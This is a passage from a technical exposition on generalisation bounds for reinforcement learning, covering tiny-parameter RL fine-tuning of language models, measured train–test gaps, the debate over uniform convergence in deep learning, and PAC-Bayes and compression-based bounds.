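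Training 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, by reinforcement learning on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on separate validation problems from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. The improvement on GSM8K was smaller in a second experiment, which used harder training problems and a different evaluation. The model scored 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Its average over six sets of maths problems rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when training changed all the parameters.

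Thirteen parameters of 16 bits give $\log|\Pi| = 208 \log 2 = 144$. For 7,500 problems the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{144}{15{,}000}} = 0.098,$$

so on average the training score exceeds the value on new problems of the same kind by at most about 10 percentage points. The tail version, at 95% confidence, is hardly larger, at 0.099.

We must fix the class before looking at the training problems. This includes the random matrices, the layers that receive a correction and the number format. We can still tune the learning rate, because the bound holds for every setting of the 13 numbers, however training arrives at it. We can also try several designs if we include them all in $|\Pi|$. Choosing the best of 1,000 designs adds 6.9 to $\log|\Pi|$ and raises the bound to 0.100, and choosing any 32-bit random seed raises it to 0.105.

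Counting only the trained parameters also requires that the base model wasn't pretrained on the problems. If it was, the 7 billion frozen parameters depend on the sample too and must be counted. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened with Qwen models, citing evidence that the pretraining data may have included similar examples. A Qwen model gained about 5 percentage points from training a single parameter, whereas Llama models barely improved when fewer than five parameters were trained. Testing on held-out problems doesn't solve this, since the base model may have been pretrained on those as well.

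Morris and colleagues suggest that 13 parameters can be enough because the base model already has the necessary knowledge and training mainly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer. They also argue that reinforcement learning requires the model to absorb less information than *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains it to imitate written solutions. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, while a written solution contains many details that may or may not matter. With 13 parameters, supervised fine-tuning reached only 83%.

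A correction can have few parameters compared with the network and still have far too many for the bound to be useful. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an adapter with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model can match the accuracy of a model trained by reinforcement learning, after learning to copy that model on only 100 problems. For a base model with 7 billion parameters, an adapter with 0.3% as many has 21 million, and the bound for 7,500 problems is about 125.

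### Measured gaps in simulated environments

Experiments can measure the difference between a trained policy's average return on its training runs and its average return on new runs. If the new runs come from the same distribution, this difference estimates $X_{\hat\pi}$, the deviation of the trained policy.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) did this for small networks in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*. They fix the random numbers in advance, as Ng and Jordan do, and distinguish the *intrinsic error*, which comes from the limited number of training runs, from the *external error*, which arises when the environment changes. For smooth environments, their bound on the intrinsic error is of order $\beta\sqrt{k/n}$, like Dudley's bound for $k$ parameters, where $\beta$ is the sensitivity of the return to the parameters.

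The simulated environment had linear dynamics and runs of 128 steps, with 128 runs for training and 128 for testing. Averaged over 100 trials, the gap was 0.204 for networks with 65,600 parameters, 0.183 for 131,300 and 0.418 for 1.1 million. Between the smallest and the largest network, $\sqrt k$ grows by a factor of four, but the gap only doubled. Sensitivity mattered even less. Making the policies smoother reduced measured sensitivity by a factor of 67 but reduced the gap only from 0.554 to 0.471. The bound correctly predicts the direction of both effects but overestimates their size.

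Changes in the environment could widen the gap much more. Shifting the starting state by 1 to 1,000 units kept the gap between 0.48 and 0.66. With the same shifts in the transitions, the gap grew from 11 at the smallest shift to 73,300 at the largest, because the error enters again at every step. Returns in this simulation were not limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Video games with computer-generated levels provide a more realistic test. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced the Procgen games, in which an agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps and then plays levels it has never seen. The agents overfitted heavily in most of the games. The sample size in the bounds is the number of levels, 500, not the 200 million steps, because replaying a level gives no information about other levels.

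Training on more levels reduces the gap. According to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), about 1,000 training levels are enough to make it small in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, while the more varied Procgen games need over 10,000. For a network with a million 16-bit parameters, the maximal inequality would require about 550 million levels to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

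### Measured gaps for language models

For language models trained by reinforcement learning, the gap on new problems of the same kind can be very small. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compares a model trained on the training problems with one trained directly on the test problems, and scores both on the test problems. The second model is scored on its own training data, while the first model's score is an unbiased estimate of its value. So if the two sets have the same size and come from the same distribution, the expected difference between the scores equals $E X_{\hat\pi}$.

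This difference was large after supervised fine-tuning but close to zero after reinforcement learning. Because the test sets were much smaller than the training sets, the researchers also trained on subsets of the training data. Both models clearly outperformed the base model, which the researchers take as evidence that the base model had not just memorised the test problems. They conclude that a score on unseen problems from the same source is no longer enough to test generalisation.

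Results are worse when the test environment differs from the training environment:

- *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one of five environments and tested them in the others. Most still improved there, but by less than in their own environment. After training on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, 7-billion-parameter models lost 3.23 points on average elsewhere. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the score fell from 28.59 to 10.25.
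- *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found the same pattern, with large gains in the training domain and frequent losses in other domains.
- *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) trained models to reason about what other people believe. They improved on the kinds of question used in training, but on a separate test called OpenToM they scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% without training.

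The bounds assume that the training and test problems come from the same distribution, so these losses do not contradict them. We could apply a bound across environments by treating each environment as one draw from a larger population. The sample size would then be the number of environments, so an agent trained in a single environment would have a sample of one. *RLVE* (2025) trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others, where performance improved consistently with the number of training environments. Even with 256 environments, the maximal inequality for 13 trained parameters lowers the bound only to 0.53.

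### Can uniform convergence explain deep learning?

*Uniform convergence* means that the estimates are close to the true values for all policies in a class at once. This is usually false when the class contains every setting of a large network's parameters. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) construct examples in which it also fails when the class is restricted to the networks that training produces.

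Their simplest example is a classifier that learns to predict a label $y$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the $n$ training examples has two parts. The first is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, so it reveals the label. The second is a vector $z$ of $D$ independent normal numbers with mean zero and variance $32/D$, which has nothing to do with the label. The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of all these numbers. One training step from zero gives the weights

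$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i z_i.$$

Suppose $D = 1{,}024\,n$. On a new example, the first part contributes 4 towards the correct label and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 1, so the classifier makes a mistake with probability 0.00003. On a training example, the sum also includes the squared length of that example's own noise vector, which is about 32, so the total is about 36. Reversing the noise in every training example changes the total to about $4 - 32 = -28$, and the classifier gets all of them wrong.

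The reversed examples are as likely as the originals because normal noise is symmetric. So for almost any data set, there is a classifier that gets every example in it wrong, although training could have produced that classifier from another, equally likely data set. Its estimated value on the first data set is 0, but its true value is nearly 1. A bound on the largest *absolute* deviation must therefore be close to 1, even though every classifier in the restricted class is almost perfect. Ignoring a few unlucky data sets doesn't help, because some data set and its reversal both remain unless the ignored sets have a total probability of at least one half.

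These deviations are negative, so they do not raise $E \sup X_\pi$, the quantity that matters for selection. Every classifier in the restricted class has a value of at least about 0.99997, so no estimate can exceed the classifier's value by more than about 0.00003, and $E \sup X_\pi$ is no larger than that.

However, symmetrisation loses this advantage. If we draw a random sign for each example, reverse the noise where the sign is −1, and train on the result, the classifier is right on the original examples with sign 1 and wrong on the others. Its rewards match the random signs perfectly, so the Rademacher complexity is about 1/2 and the bound is about 1. Nagarajan and Kolter limit their claim to two-sided bounds and remark that the existing tools are not easy to make one-sided.

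They found similar behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres with radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

They also tested published bounds that depend on the size of a network's weights rather than the number of weights. For networks trained on $n$ examples to recognise handwritten digits, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds increased at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$ because the weights grew. This happened with very small training batches, and the bounds behaved better with larger ones. The critique also does not rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes an explicit penalty on large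 weights.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexamples but deny that they make the method useless. They compare the learned predictor with a *surrogate*, a similar predictor from a better-behaved class. Uniform convergence bounds the surrogate's deviation, and other arguments bound the differences between the two predictors. In the example above, the surrogate could be the same classifier without its noise weights $w_2$. The two almost always agree on new examples, so their values are nearly equal. But we can know this only if we know how the noise behaves on new examples, which uniform convergence does not establish. Nagarajan and Kolter had also considered the simplified classifier and argued that a bound for it doesn't fully explain why the original works.

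Another reply, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), uses the Gaussian width of a class to bound the error of every predictor in it that fits the training data perfectly. The bound explains why some linear models predict well despite fitting noisy data exactly, but its proof requires normally distributed data. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as uniform convergence. Uniform convergence can work for a modified predictor or for a class that depends on the data, but in these examples the standard two-sided bound fails for the original predictors.

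### Bounds that depend on the chosen policy

The maximal inequality treats all policies in the class alike. We can instead give each policy its own allowance, as generic chaining does for links. Before seeing the data, we choose a *prior*, a weight $P(\pi)$ for each policy such that the weights sum to at most 1. We then allow the bound for $\pi$ to fail with probability $\delta P(\pi)$. For returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound and the union bound give, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all policies at once,

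$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(\pi)) + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Equal weights give the bound for a finite class. With unequal weights, a policy with a large weight gets a better guarantee, and the size of the class no longer matters. The prior can be any guess that does not depend on the data. A bad guess weakens the bound but does not make it false.

We can choose the weights by file size. If we can describe a policy in $C$ bits, using a code in which no description is the beginning of another, we can set $P(\pi) = 2^{-C}$. The class may then contain every possible network, and the penalty depends only on how much we can compress the one we choose. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that such bounds explain why large networks generalise, because they can fit complicated data but tend towards solutions that compress well.

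For example, there are $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. With 1,000 test questions, giving every prompt equal weight yields a bound of 0.76 on the average overstatement. If the prior is instead a language model that gives each token of the chosen prompt a probability of 1/8, the corresponding penalty is 0.32. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) also notes that uninformative priors can make the bounds useless for small samples, and looks for more informative ones.

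*PAC-Bayes bounds* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea to a policy drawn at random from a distribution $Q$. They replace $\log(1/P(\pi))$ with the KL divergence of $Q$ from the prior, apart from small terms. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, $Q$ can spread over all of them, which reduces the divergence. Wang and colleagues describe the trade-off for reinforcement learning, where more noise in the weights reduces the penalty but may also reduce the return.

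A similar trade-off arises for policies that choose a route or a schedule by solving an optimisation problem, where a tiny change in the parameters can switch the solution. In *Generalization Bounds of Surrogate Policies for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Aubin-Frankowski, De Castro and colleagues (2026) add noise of size $\lambda$ to the objective. Under their stronger condition, the noise causes a bias of order $\lambda$, and the estimation error is of order $1/(\lambda\sqrt n)$. The best balance is $\lambda = n^{-1/4}$, which makes both terms of order $n^{-1/4}$.

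Informative bounds for large networks are fairly recent. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces them from a 2017 PAC-Bayes bound by Dziugaite and Roy to a 2022 compression method. The 2022 method gave an upper bound of 40.9% on the error rate of an ImageNet classifier. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

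Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained such bounds for a language model trained by reinforcement learning. They first trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B with a large adapter. They then trained a second copy to imitate it while changing only 3,984 parameters, using the same kind of correction as the 13-parameter experiment. They rounded each of these parameters to one of five values and compressed the result. The penalty in the bound depends only on the length of the final model's description, so the bound puts no limit on the first stage.

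A language model also picks its words at random, so they again treat this randomness as noise drawn in advance, and average over 64 answers per problem. The table gives the margin by which the model's value may fall below its measured accuracy, calculated from their formula at 95% confidence. The margin includes 0.022 for measuring accuracy on only a random sample of 4,096 training problems.

| Task | Training problems | Compressed size, bits | Margin |
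|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.083 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the measured accuracy of the untrained model, so the model had learned something in training that carries over to new problems of the same kind. Compression was essential, because the margin for mathematics would be 0.27 if each of the 3,984 numbers took 16 bits. The guarantee applies to the compressed model, which kept 84% to 97% of the first model's accuracy.

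If the only aim is to certify a model, fresh data is much more efficient. With 4,096 fresh problems and 64 answers to each, the margin is 0.024, with no penalty for the model's size. The fresh problems can also come from a different distribution, and the guarantee then applies to that distribution. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four models on the other three tasks this way. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the untrained model's accuracy. The model trained on mathematics gained 25.9 points on general knowledge, while the one trained on database queries was 4 points below the untrained model on mathematics.

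Their experiments stop at 4 billion parameters, and they note that nobody has yet compressed much larger models enough without losing accuracy. Larger models may be easier to compress in the relevant sense. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of the performance of full training. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes a model through training data that models generate, instead of through its rounded weights. For language models trained on the same 2 billion tokens, both the resulting bounds and the true test loss improve as the models grow.
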